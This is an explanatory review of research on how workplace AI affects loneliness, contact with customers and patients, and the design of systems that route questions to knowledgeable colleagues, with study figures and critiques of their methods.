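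Less contact doesn't always make people lonelier. Researchers often define loneliness as the gap between the connection people want and the connection they have, so an overloaded tax expert could lose 20 conversations a week and feel no lonelier. A study of 1,000 knowledge workers described by Boston University (2024) used this definition and found high levels of loneliness even among people with plenty of in-person contact. But research that Zhao and colleagues review found that even brief everyday interactions contribute to a feeling of belonging.

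### What people do with the time AI saves

Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. People who had used generative AI for work in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about 18 minutes in an eight-hour day. About half of them had saved little or no time. Those who saved more time did not produce more, and the share of the working day that users spent on breaks and idle time rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about six minutes a day. Suh and Oh did not ask whether users spent those minutes with colleagues or alone.

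If AI saved the accountant those 18 minutes but also replaced three five-minute conversations, the accountant would have to spend 15 of the 18 minutes with other people to have as much contact as before.

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing records from more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised the share of browsing time that went to leisure sites by about 30 percentage points, but didn't change the time households spent on productive online tasks, such as studying and job hunting. The records cover only home computers, so these households may also have seen more of their friends, but much of the extra leisure browsing was presumably solitary.

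In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) question whether AI frees up any time. They analysed the time diaries of about 124,000 Americans from 2004 to 2023. People in occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure worked 2.25 hours a week more than people in occupations at the 25th, and had about an hour and a half less leisure. Most of the lost leisure was time away from screens, including time spent socialising.

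After ChatGPT's release, the difference in working time grew by another 3.75 hours a week between 2022 and 2023. AI alone seems unlikely to have caused such a large increase, since even in early 2026 generative AI took up only about two hours of a 40-hour week in the United States. AI could lengthen the working day in other ways, such as by raising employers' expectations, but something else was probably also changing in these occupations. The study also measured exposure to AI, not whether people used it.

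None of these studies shows people using the time AI saves them to be with each other. This may still happen in some workplaces, but it doesn't seem to happen automatically.

### Loneliness after working with AI

The best-known early evidence on AI and loneliness at work comes from *No Person Is an Island* (Tang, Koopman and colleagues, 2023). The paper relies on the social affiliation model, which the psychologists O'Connor and Rosenblood proposed in 1996. In this model, people want a certain amount of connection and automatically check whether they are getting it, using signals such as a smile or an interested reply. When they get too little, they feel driven to do something about it.

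Tang and colleagues argue that working with AI sets off this checking, because people treat AI systems a little like coworkers, but that the expected signals never come. They predicted that some people would want more company and seek it by helping coworkers. They also predicted that people might feel lonely, and then sleep badly or drink more after work. They expected both reactions to be stronger in people with attachment anxiety, who want close relationships but worry about being abandoned.

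The researchers tested this in four studies with 794 employees in total:

- In Taiwan, 166 engineers at a biomedical company answered surveys over three weeks. They used AI to design and test procedures and equipment.
- In Indonesia, 120 property consultants took part in a field experiment. They normally used AI to match customers with properties and estimate prices. For three days, a random half used it as much as possible and the rest did without it.
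- In the United States, 214 workers from many industries advised an imaginary lemonade stand in an online simulation. They worked either alone or with an AI adviser that had a synthetic voice.
- In Malaysia, 294 employees of a technology company took part in another three-day field experiment. They used different AI systems for finance, operations, marketing and accounting, such as one that forecast financial performance.

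In the three workplace studies, coworkers rated how much help employees gave. Relatives reported on the employees' drinking and sleep in Taiwan and Indonesia, while the Malaysian employees reported their own. The American participants reported only what they intended or expected to do after the simulation.

People who worked more with AI felt lonelier and wanted more company in all four studies. Those who wanted more company gave, or intended to give, more help. Lonelier people had, or expected to have, more trouble sleeping. They also drank more in Taiwan and Malaysia and intended to drink more in the United States, but loneliness was not significantly linked to drinking in Indonesia. Attachment anxiety strengthened the desire for company in every study, and loneliness in every study except the Taiwanese one.

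The findings on help, sleep and drinking each combine two links, such as one from working with AI to loneliness and another from loneliness to poor sleep. Even if both links hold, people who worked with AI did not necessarily sleep worse overall. The table shows the simple correlations between working with AI and each outcome.

| Study | Loneliness | Desire for company | Help given | Drinking | Insomnia |
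|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Indonesia | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| United States (intentions) | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.19 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Malaysia | 0.23 | 0.47 | −0.08 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |

People who worked with AI did not give significantly more help in any of the studies. This may be because AI had two opposing effects. In the Malaysian data, AI raised the desire for company by 1.47 points, and each point was associated with 0.10 points more help, a gain of about 0.15. But AI also raised loneliness by 0.70 points, and each point was associated with 0.22 points less help, a loss of about 0.15 that cancelled out the gain. Employers therefore have little reason to expect AI to make a team more helpful.

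The evidence on sleep and drinking is mixed too. Relatives in Taiwan and Indonesia reported more sleep problems and more drinking among people who worked more with AI. Neither pattern appeared in Malaysia, and the Americans who had worked with AI intended to drink less.

### Why AI made people lonelier in these studies

The loneliness result is more consistent, but its size varies widely. The AI group was lonelier by about 1.2 standard deviations in Indonesia, 0.4 in the United States and 0.5 in Malaysia. The Indonesian figure is very large for three days of using software the consultants already knew.

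The American result has a more serious problem, which is that its two groups may not be comparable. The published correlations imply that the people in the AI group were on average nearly eight years older than the others and had scored much lower before the task on avoiding closeness to other people. Random assignment would almost never produce differences that large. The Malaysian groups were well matched, which makes that experiment the most convincing of the four. Even there, people knew whether the researchers had told them to use AI, and using it "as much as possible" is more than most people do.

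AI seems to have made people lonelier without reducing their contact with others, so the prediction about lost occasions for contact doesn't explain these results well. In Indonesia and Malaysia, people in the AI group reported talking to coworkers about as often as people in the other group. The Americans without AI worked alone, so the AI adviser did not replace a human one.

That fits the social affiliation model better, although Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the studies to separate the two explanations. However, the model applies only if people expect something social from the software, which is more plausible for a talking adviser than for a program that forecasts budgets.

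The data also come from 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Modern chatbots thank people, encourage them and ask how a meeting went. They may satisfy some of the need for connection, or raise expectations they don't fulfil.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when people stop using AI. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 US ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people who depended on it most. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

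About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore tests whether practical uses of AI, rather than companionship, affect people's social lives.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI, compared with one day (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
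| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (not significant) |

People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely and saw more people in person. The average difference in time spent socialising was not significant, but it grew steadily over the two weeks. Emotional state and general psychological well-being did not change detectably.

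The study also found no detectable change in working time, although the prediction that AI saves time implies that people should need longer to do the same work without it. They may have got less done, since the study recorded hours but not output.

The fall in loneliness is small. The average person in the two-week group would rank at about the 46th percentile of the one-day group for loneliness. The estimate is also imprecise, and by a rough calculation the true effect plausibly lies between 0.01 and 0.19 standard deviations. The researchers had planned the sample to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations.

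In the two-week group, 42.3% of people reported little or no change in their social interactions, 41.5% reported an improvement, and 8.8% said that things had got worse or gave mixed answers. A small average effect may therefore mean that some people benefit noticeably while many others don't benefit at all.

Some of these accounts directly support the occasions-lost prediction. About 8% of people said they had turned to others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Another 9% said they had more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices. AI had been taking up time that this second group could have spent with other people.

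Loneliness fell no further among people who had used AI for more minutes a day, though they should have gained most from giving it up if AI simply took time away from friends. It did fall further among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. Someone who has asked ChatGPT first since 2023 may have lost the habit of asking anyone else. But early adopters may also differ from later users in other ways.

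The social affiliation model predicts that people who are short of connection after working with AI will seek company. In this experiment, people had more contact with others once they stopped using AI. If AI does create a drive to seek company, it doesn't seem strong enough to make up for the contact people lose.

### Expectations, dropouts and everyday life

Participants could tell whether ChatGPT was blocked, unlike patients in a drug trial, who don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. The participants' expectations may therefore have affected their answers. People who believe that AI isolates them may report feeling less lonely without it, or make a point of calling a friend.

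The study included the one-day group partly to limit this problem. Both groups were paid to give up AI, which made their experiences more alike than if one group had carried on as normal. But participants still knew whether they had to give it up for one day or 14, and the two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71.

Two results suggest that expectations were not the whole explanation. Participants who gave up AI did not report better moods, as they probably would have if they were just pleased with themselves for giving it up. The difference in socialising also grew over time, whereas expectations should affect answers from the first day.

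Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely, this time by 0.16 standard deviations. It also reported higher competence and autonomy, by 0.18 standard deviations each, neither of which had differed significantly when the experiment ended. Only 442 of the original 625 people answered this follow-up survey, including 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group.

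Dropouts probably don't explain the whole result, but they could easily account for part of it. Suppose the people who dropped out of the two-week group were like those who stayed. The difference between the groups would then disappear if the dropouts from the one-day group were about half a standard deviation less lonely than those who remained, which would be a large gap.

The figures on AI use are a further reason for caution. At the follow-up, the two-week group said they were using AI much less than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the fall in use did not differ significantly between the groups. Some people may have exaggerated how well they had learned to live without AI, and they may have been similarly optimistic in their answers about loneliness. They may also have cut down on other AI services, which the ChatGPT records would not show.

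Even if the effect is real, it concerns everyday life as a whole. The researchers recruited ChatGPT users rather than the staff of particular workplaces, and blocked AI at home as well as at work. Their measures of loneliness and social contact did not separate colleagues from friends and family, so most of the improvement could have happened outside work. The experiment also did not measure whether people found their work more meaningful.

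In the experiment by Chow and colleagues, people who imagined using AI were less inclined to involve a colleague, but nobody knew whether such intentions would affect real relationships. Zhao and colleagues make such an effect more believable by showing that practical uses of AI can probably affect how much contact people have, at least a little.

### Lonely workers who use AI

Constance Noonan Hadley of Boston University and Sarah Wright of the University of Canterbury surveyed 1,545 US knowledge workers who regularly used AI. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'*, 74% used it for at least one kind of personal or social support. The most common kind was career advice (64%), but half used AI for friendship and enjoyment, and 35% for emotional support or to cope with stress.

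The CHRO Association's *Keeping the Human Connection in the Workplace in an AI World* reports that 16% of respondents scored high on a scale of loneliness at work, 36% medium and 48% low. Only 12% said that using AI made them feel less lonely, although half used it for friendship and enjoyment. One respondent described the relationship with AI as a "false friendship".

The survey does not establish that AI made these workers lonely. Everyone in it used AI, so there was no comparison group of people who didn't, and loneliness may itself lead people to use AI. Hadley told Canadian HR Reporter that the data do not indicate that talking with AI makes people lonelier in general, though she added that "it also doesn't solve for loneliness".

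Loneliness may also affect how people see AI. Lonelier respondents were more likely to fear that AI would replace them or make their jobs worse, and to think their managers were handling it badly. When surveyed workers are unhappy and have a low opinion of AI, the reason may therefore be loneliness that began before their workplace adopted it.

Hadley nevertheless worries about the future. She says she now often doesn't contact colleagues, outside experts or research assistants when she once would have. She and Wright also suggest that people could get used to AI because it is easier to deal with than a colleague, and lose social skills as a result. A survey taken at one time can't test either concern.

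Hadley's statement is compatible with the two-week experiment, because a survey like this would easily miss an effect of that size. In the experiment, giving up AI lowered general loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations. If it lowered loneliness at work by the same amount, and scores follow a bell curve, the share of these workers with medium or high loneliness would fall from 52% to about 48%, and those still lonely would be so for reasons that have little to do with AI.

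## Contact with customers, patients and clients

Refunding a client the company has overcharged may be the most obviously useful thing an accountant does all day. AI can change this contact with clients in three ways. It may deal with clients instead of staff, handle the simple cases and leave staff the hard ones, or do the paperwork and leave staff more time for clients.

### Fundraisers who met a scholarship student

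The best-known evidence that workers are affected by meeting the people they serve comes from a university fundraising office. Its callers asked former students for donations, part of which paid for scholarships. The work was repetitive, people often turned them down, and they never met the students who benefited. In *Impact and the art of motivation maintenance*, Grant, Campbell and colleagues (2007) arranged for 17 of the 39 callers to meet a student who had received a scholarship. They spent five minutes reading his letter about what the scholarship had done for him and five more asking him about his classes and plans. Twelve others read the same letter and discussed it among themselves, and the remaining ten carried on as usual.

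The office recorded each caller's phone time and donations for one week before the session and one week a month after it.

| Group | Phone time before (minutes) | Phone time after (minutes) | Donations before | Donations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met the student | 108 | 261 | $186 | $503 |
| Read the letter only | 143 | 147 | $252 | $254 |
| Neither | 120 | 179 | $232 | $261 |

Only the callers who met the student improved significantly. Those who only read the letter had the same break from the phones, the same attention from a manager and much of the same information, so none of these can explain the difference.

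The size of the effect is hard to believe, though. Ten minutes in a break room more than doubled the time people spent on the phone a month later. The groups were tiny, and only 33 callers had phone-time figures for both weeks. Callers met the student if they happened to be working when he was available, so the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways. The group that met him also started with the lowest figures, so some of its improvement may just have been recovery from a bad week.

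A follow-up study of 45 callers, *Employees without a Cause* (Grant, 2008), found an even larger effect. Managers invited a student with a research fellowship to spend 15 minutes talking to the 23 callers who were at work one Wednesday and answering their questions. A month later, those callers were raising an average of $2,084 a week, up from $412, while the others had gone from $455 to $620. Shifts again determined who attended. Results also varied so much between callers that a few very successful ones could account for much of the increase. Grant acknowledges that callers may have used the student's story to persuade donors. If so, donations could have risen without the callers finding their work more meaningful.

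Neither of these experiments measured how meaningful the callers found their jobs. Two laboratory experiments in the 2007 paper come closer to explaining why contact helps. In one, 30 students edited job application letters for a fellow student called Eric, played by someone working for the researchers. Half of them first chatted with him for about four minutes about subjects such as sports and the weather. These students spent 31 minutes on the letters, compared with 24 for the others. They also felt more strongly that they were helping him, which largely accounted for the extra time. In the other experiment, Eric neither spoke nor smiled. Seeing him could still make people work longer, but the effect depended on whether they thought he needed a job to stay in college or just wanted spending money.

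Contact therefore seems to work partly by showing people that they help others, which is the beneficence that Martela and Riekki found closely linked to meaningful work. The fundraisers already talked to donors all day, some of them rude, but donors weren't the people their work helped. Workers in call centres and clinics usually do talk to the people they help, though debt collectors usually don't.

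Later research supports the basic finding. In *Experimental evidence on the relationship between public service motivation and job performance*, Bellé (2013) ran a field experiment with nurses at an Italian public hospital. According to Bocconi University, the 90 nurses assembled surgical kits for an international cooperation project. Meeting people who would benefit from the kits made the nurses more persistent, productive and vigilant. Because the job, country and researcher were all different, the original result is less likely to have been due to chance.

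Cheaper substitutes for contact seem to have weaker effects. Vogel and Willems (2022), in *The Effects of Making Public Service Employees Aware*, tested a short exercise in which people recall the good their work does. Hansen (2022) repeated the test with 412 participants, and the results suggested that such exercises probably have smaller effects on real public servants than on paid survey respondents. This finding and the results for fundraisers who only read a letter give employers some reason to doubt that showing customers' thank-you messages on a screen can replace meeting customers.

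### When software replaces the contact

On Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, customers who want a refund first deal with a chatbot. It looks up the order and suggests a solution from a fixed list. They can move on to a person only if that fails, as Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generative AI in Action*. The platform receives about 400,000 requests a day for this kind of help.

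Staff whose customers deal only with a chatbot are in much the same position as the car engineers and textbook editors that Grant and colleagues mention, who rarely meet the drivers and readers they serve. The staff's work may help as many people as before, but they see less of the result. Some would be glad of that. Research that Grant and colleagues review shows that contact with hostile or ungrateful people is stressful and exhausting. Their own experiments involved only a polite student and Eric, who was either friendly or silent.

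Replacement can also go badly for the staff who remain. In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. That August, the bank reversed the cuts, apologised and admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it still needed the jobs. Customers kept their access to these employees, who had spent weeks expecting to lose their jobs.

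Some governments now want to guarantee that customers can reach a person. Under an EU directive adopted in 2023, customers who buy financial services at a distance, such as online loans, can ask for a human if the company uses online tools such as chatbots. They can do so before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply these rules from June 2026. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2025, would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a person in the United States on request.

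These rules protect customers but may do little for the employees who serve them. A company could comply by putting a few employees at the end of a long queue, where they would deal only with customers who had already argued with a chatbot. The employees would still have contact with customers, but little of it would be the respectful kind that Grant and colleagues tested.

### When staff get the hard cases

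A chatbot can change a support agent's job without taking over every conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent spends 300 minutes a day with customers, and that an easy case takes five minutes and a hard one 15. A chatbot takes over 80% of the easy cases, and the employer reduces the number of agents so that those who remain are as busy as before.

| Illustrative day | Easy cases | Hard cases | Time spent on hard cases |
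|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 30 | 10 | 50% |
| After the chatbot | 10 | 17 | 83% |

The agent now deals with two thirds more hard cases and has far fewer easy ones in between, so the working day has become harder even though no single case has.

Ghosh and colleagues summarise research by Waardenburg on an organisation that automated its straightforward customer service tasks. Employees then spent more of their time giving emotional support, which they found more meaningful. But they missed the simple "take-a-breather" tasks, and the "psychological heaviness" of the remaining work made them less satisfied. An employer who asked only about meaning or only about satisfaction would therefore get an incomplete picture of the change.

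The conversations left to human agents can be difficult. On Taobao, before the Alibaba experiment began, 35% of the customers who rated their chat with a human agent gave it one or two points out of five. After 38% of chats, the customer came back about the same problem within three days. However, customers rated only about 15% of chats, and those with strong feelings may be more likely to leave a rating. There are no comparable figures from before the chatbot, so it's unclear how much of the dissatisfaction comes from the chatbot screening out easy cases.

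### When AI suggests what to say

AI can also help the agent during the conversation. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from US customers by text chat. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that read the conversation and suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour.

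Customers also treated the agents better. Swearing, verbal abuse and messages typed in capitals were common in these chats. The researchers used a language model to score the tone of each customer's messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Access to the assistant raised the average by 0.18, or half a standard deviation, which is a large effect compared with most in this field. Requests to speak to a manager, which had occurred in about 6% of chats, fell by almost a quarter. The improvement in tone was smallest for the most skilled and experienced agents.

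The agents' own tone hardly changed, so customers may have been kinder because they got help sooner, not because the agents sounded more sympathetic. But the agents' messages had scored very high from the start, so the measure could not have shown much of an increase in warmth.

Fewer agents left, too. Among those with less than six months' experience, the share leaving was about 10 percentage points lower with the assistant than the usual 25%. This result is less reliable than the others because a person can leave only once, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't compare the same agent's behaviour with and without AI. The company may also have given the assistant first to people it expected to stay. Managers thought that some agents had earned larger bonuses thanks to AI, and better pay could have encouraged them to stay even if customers treated them no better.

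The Alibaba experiment is a stricter test because the company assigned the tool at random. It involved 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them saw AI suggestions about what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. The average agent with access used the suggestions in 29% of chats on a given day.

Access to the suggestions raised customers' ratings by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would raise ratings by 0.18 points. Customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem, so they were slightly happier with the conversation but did not get a better solution. Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast with the American customers' much improved tone. The American study scored what customers wrote during a chat, while Ni and colleagues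 used ratings given afterwards. The customers' problems were also different, and Ni and colleagues assigned access randomly, which leaves less room for other influences.

With AI, agents at Alibaba replied faster and sent a larger share of the messages, while customers sent shorter and simpler messages, fewer pictures and more brief replies of agreement. Typing less is an improvement for a customer who wants a refund, but the agent may learn less about them. The students who edited Eric's letters worked harder after four minutes of small talk unrelated to the task, and an efficient chat leaves little room for that. Neither study tested whether losing this contact matters to agents, who at Alibaba were typically already handling two or three chats at once.

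Among the fifth of agents whom customers had rated most highly before the experiment, ratings fell with AI, and more customers were dissatisfied or came back with the same problem. When these agents used the suggestions, they spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer and were slower to reply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small drop in quality among the most skilled agents. If the people who are best with customers get the most out of dealing with them, they have the most to lose from a tool that interferes with that contact, so it makes sense to let them switch the tool off.

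### AI that takes notes for doctors

Medicine is the best test of whether taking away paperwork leaves more time for people. An AI scribe drafts the medical note from the audio of a consultation, and the doctor checks and signs it. In principle, the doctor can look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI scribes or to neither for two months. Doctors with Nabla cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with doctors without a scribe, which is less than half a minute on a five-minute note. Microsoft's scribe made no significant difference. One reason for the small saving is that doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits. There were also signs of less burnout, but this was not the trial's main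 outcome.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* (Afshar and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer benefit. Sixty-six clinicians in Wisconsin started using an AI scribe at different times, in random order. They spent about half an hour less a day on documentation with it. A combined score for exhaustion and detachment from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. The detachment questions were about feeling less connected to patients, but the score doesn't separate detachment from tiredness, and clinicians knew whether they had a scribe. Professional fulfilment, which includes how meaningful people find their work, did not rise significantly.

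The main results of these trials don't show whether patients got more attention. Olson and colleagues (2025) asked about this in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians in six US health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, clinicians reported that they could focus better on their patients, and the share with burnout fell from 52% to 39%. However, the study had no comparison group, and people who are keen to try a new tool may be more likely to rate it well.

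An AI scribe can improve a consultation even if it saves no time, because a doctor who isn't typing can listen more closely. Any time it does save may not give patients longer consultations, since the clinic could use it for extra appointments.

### What workers expect in different sectors

People's expectations of AI depend partly on where they find meaning in their current work. In early 2024, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 24 people, eight each from IT, service work (all in restaurants, half of them as waiters) and healthcare (all doctors). The researchers asked them about their current jobs, then asked them to imagine working with an AI of their choice.

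Most people in every group expected their work to remain meaningful, but for different reasons. Five of the IT workers found meaning in their impact, such as improving things for the people who use their software, which seldom requires meeting them. Six expected their work to stay meaningful because AI would be a tool that made them more efficient. Seven of the doctors thought their work would still be worthwhile because they would still treat people and be responsible for their lives. The eighth worried about an AI that diagnosed patients and prescribed medicines, because "then there is no place for me".

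Five of the restaurant workers found their jobs meaningful, four of them because they met and talked to different people. All five expected the work to stay meaningful, largely because they would still have those conversations. The other three found their jobs routine and expected them to stay boring. But four of the eight imagined AI presenting the menu and taking orders, and three imagined it talking to customers. They apparently didn't notice that this would remove many of their chances to have the conversations they valued.

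These interviews can't predict what will happen, because each group had only eight people and most of the restaurant workers had never used AI. They are more useful for showing what people would miss. Contact alone is not always enough. Two of the doctors worked in critical care, which one of them called "a thankless job". Their patients arrive very ill and move to an ordinary ward once they improve, so the doctors rarely talk to them afterwards. A visit from a former patient might help in a way that better note-taking software would not.

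## Designing AI to send problems to colleagues

Expert routing means directing a question to the person best placed to answer it, instead of or as well as having an AI answer it. For example, an AI assistant that explains how to record a refund could also mention that someone in sales has dealt with the client for years. People still get an answer in seconds when that is all they need, and are referred to a colleague when they would gain more from talking to one.

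Many workers would welcome an AI that refers them to colleagues who can help. Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534 about what makes a great co-worker, human or AI. One interviewee had contacted a dozen teams in a week to find out who could help. Survey respondents cared more about an AI directing them to the right source of expertise than about a human colleague doing so. But this demand doesn't show that such referrals work, and no study has yet shown that they restore relationships between colleagues or make work more meaningful.

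### From a question to an introduction

For the accountant's refund, routing would take seven steps:

1. Recognise the question. The system has to tell a request for help from an instruction such as "shorten this email", and identify the topic.
2. Judge whether a person would add something. The bookkeeping rule is in the manual, but the client's habit of disputing refunds may not be.
3. Find who knows. The system searches profiles that people have written themselves, or infers their knowledge from documents and messages.
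4. Check availability and workload. A colleague who is free this afternoon may already have answered five questions this week.
5. Ask for consent. The accountant decides whether to involve anyone, and the colleague can then decline without embarrassment.
6. Make the introduction. The system puts the two in direct contact, with a short summary of the problem.
7. Record the answer. The record keeps what others can reuse and names the person to contact about the rest.

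Chow and colleagues suggest that AI could help people write a clear, focused request to a colleague. Tagging the colleague into a long conversation with the AI is easier, but they then have to read it all to find the problem, which is another form of workslop.

Colleagues' answers can be hard to record for reuse. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), which proposes rules for work shared between people and AI agents, gives the example of a 500-person organisation whose chatbot answers about 70% of staff questions adequately. An employee asks whether adoption counts for parental leave, and the chatbot can't answer. Someone in human resources (HR) replies by email, but three weeks later another employee asks the same question. The paper proposes that the chatbot instead send HR a short question with three possible answers, a deadline, and a default of "needs case-by-case" if nobody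 replies. Answering takes 30 seconds, and the chatbot can reuse the reply.

An AI that answers from a record of what colleagues know suits a question about parental leave, since the employee may not want to discuss adoption with colleagues, but it also means the employee and the HR specialist never speak. The same design would preserve what a salesperson knows about a client while removing any reason for an accountant to call the salesperson. A better record would give the accounting rule and name the person who handled the last dispute, so the next accountant would get the rule at once and still know whom to ask about the client.

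### Questions that need a person

Simple facts should usually stay with the machine, because a colleague adds little and loses time. The main exception is a fact that nobody has written down, which needs a person once. Four other kinds of question are better suited to people:

- Judgement, such as whether to press a good client over an unpaid invoice. Somebody has to weigh the risks and answer for the decision.
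- Shared history, such as why the team gave that client a discount last year.
- Reassurance, such as whether a mistake is as serious as it feels. A colleague who once made the same mistake can truthfully say so.
- Early ideas. Chow and colleagues point out that a list of ideas from AI can look complete while lacking the unexpected suggestions a colleague might make. Novices may find this especially hard to notice.

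In Chow and colleagues' experiment, using AI reduced people's interest in a colleague's input most when they were brainstorming. During brainstorming, it is therefore especially important that the assistant suggest a colleague before it lists its own ideas.

### Answer Garden and Aardvark

Researchers built such systems long before chatbots. Ackerman (1994), in *Augmenting the Organizational Memory*, tested Answer Garden, which helped programmers with widely used graphics software. They clicked through diagnostic questions to reach a stored answer. If they didn't find one, they could type a question, which the system sent anonymously to an expert. The expert replied by email and could add common questions to the database.

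The main trial took place in an MIT research group and a Harvard extension class. Of 59 potential users, 35 used the system, for a total of 194 sessions. They sent a question to an expert in 53% of those sessions. Most users were satisfied if they got a correct answer quickly, whether it came from the database or a person.

Routing questions to colleagues may not be enough to bring them closer. Answer Garden made it less embarrassing to ask, but the expert didn't learn who needed help, so the exchange could hardly start a relationship. Ackerman also warned that if organisations used such a system to stop people interrupting experts, both sides might lose social contact, because people visit a colleague's office for more than information.

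About a third of users had trouble with how specific the answers were or how much they explained. Ackerman suspected that always sending questions to experts was a mistake. Embarrassment and the expectation of returning a favour normally lead people to ask someone near their own level, who is more likely to explain things in a way they can use. By that reasoning, a router should sometimes send an accountant's question to a colleague who sits nearby instead of the company's leading tax expert.

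Aardvark, a public service launched in 2009, did more to connect people. It sent questions by instant message or email to people in the asker's extended social network, such as friends of friends. Horowitz and Kamvar (2010), in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Social Search Engine*, give the formula it used to score each possible helper:

*s(i, j, q) = p(i | j) × Σₜ p(i | t) p(t | q)*

Here *i* is the helper, *j* the person asking, *q* the question and *t* a topic. The sum combines how likely the question is to be about each topic with how strongly that topic is associated with the helper. The first term, *p(i | j)*, estimates how well the two people suit each other regardless of the question, using clues such as mutual friends, similar vocabulary and similar politeness. Aardvark then favoured people who were online and had not recently received a request.

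Aardvark first showed a possible helper only the topic of a question, and the helper could reply "sure", "pass" or "busy". Helpers saw the question and the asker's name after replying "sure", and nobody else found out if they passed. They could ask why Aardvark had chosen them, and usually got less than one request a day. Aardvark used a web search to automatically answer simple factual questions, such as the time or the weather.

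By October 2009, Aardvark had 90,361 users. About 88% of questions received an answer, and the median wait was under seven minutes. Askers rated 76% of answers from their own network as good, compared with 68% of answers from outside it. People in the asker's network may have better understood what the asker wanted, or askers may have rated them more kindly.

Horowitz and Kamvar also had 200 Aardvark users try their questions on Google. The users found a satisfactory answer about equally often with each service, but rated Aardvark's answers 3.93 out of 5 and Google's 3.07. They had chosen to send these questions to Aardvark, though, sometimes because they had already searched Google without success.

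Horowitz and Kamvar remark that Aardvark's users found answering questions very gratifying. Aardvark had picked them for their expertise, and the people they helped often thanked them. This remark is the closest thing to evidence about mattering from either system, but the paper gives no figures to support it, Horowitz worked for Aardvark, and the users were volunteers rather than employees with deadlines.

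### Systems that use language models

Older systems relied heavily on people listing their own expertise, but language models can try to infer it from everyday work. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) tested seven models on 27,188 messages from one company's Slack workplace chat. The models estimated how well people knew particular topics, and 27 users, a third of them students, rated their own knowledge of those topics from 0 to 100.

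The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 21 points on average, and the three OpenAI models by about 33. These are large errors, since guessing 50 every time would be off by only 25 points if the users' own ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But beyond a small minimum, more messages from someone didn't reliably improve the estimate, perhaps because people rarely mention much of what they know in chat. Watanabe and Ishimaru haven't yet built the part that recommends a colleague.

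*Announcing People Skills general availability and new Skills agent* (Mighell, 2025) describes a commercial Microsoft system that infers employees' skills from their documents, emails, chats and meetings. Colleagues can then search for an expert through Copilot. More than 100,000 Microsoft employees had access before the launch. Mighell, who works for Microsoft, calls the skill profiles accurate but gives no error rate and doesn't report whether people contacted the experts they found. In March 2026, Microsoft began retiring a separate "People agent" and moving its main functions into Copilot. Microsoft says organisations with Copilot licences can now also extend the skill profiles to staff on two of its standard business plans.

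*LLM-Powered Knowledge Graphs for Enterprise Intelligence and Analytics* (2025) describes a similar system. A user uploads a discussion thread, and the system lists likely experts based on people's contributions to tasks, meetings and messages.

Some systems collect knowledge from employees instead of introducing them to each other. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that works out whom to question in order to document a company's data. The agent achieved 94.9% "full-knowledge recall" across 864 simulations. But the companies were artificial, and real employees may be less patient with repeated questions from an AI. Even if the agent worked as well in a real office, people might have fewer reasons to talk to each other once it had written down what they knew.

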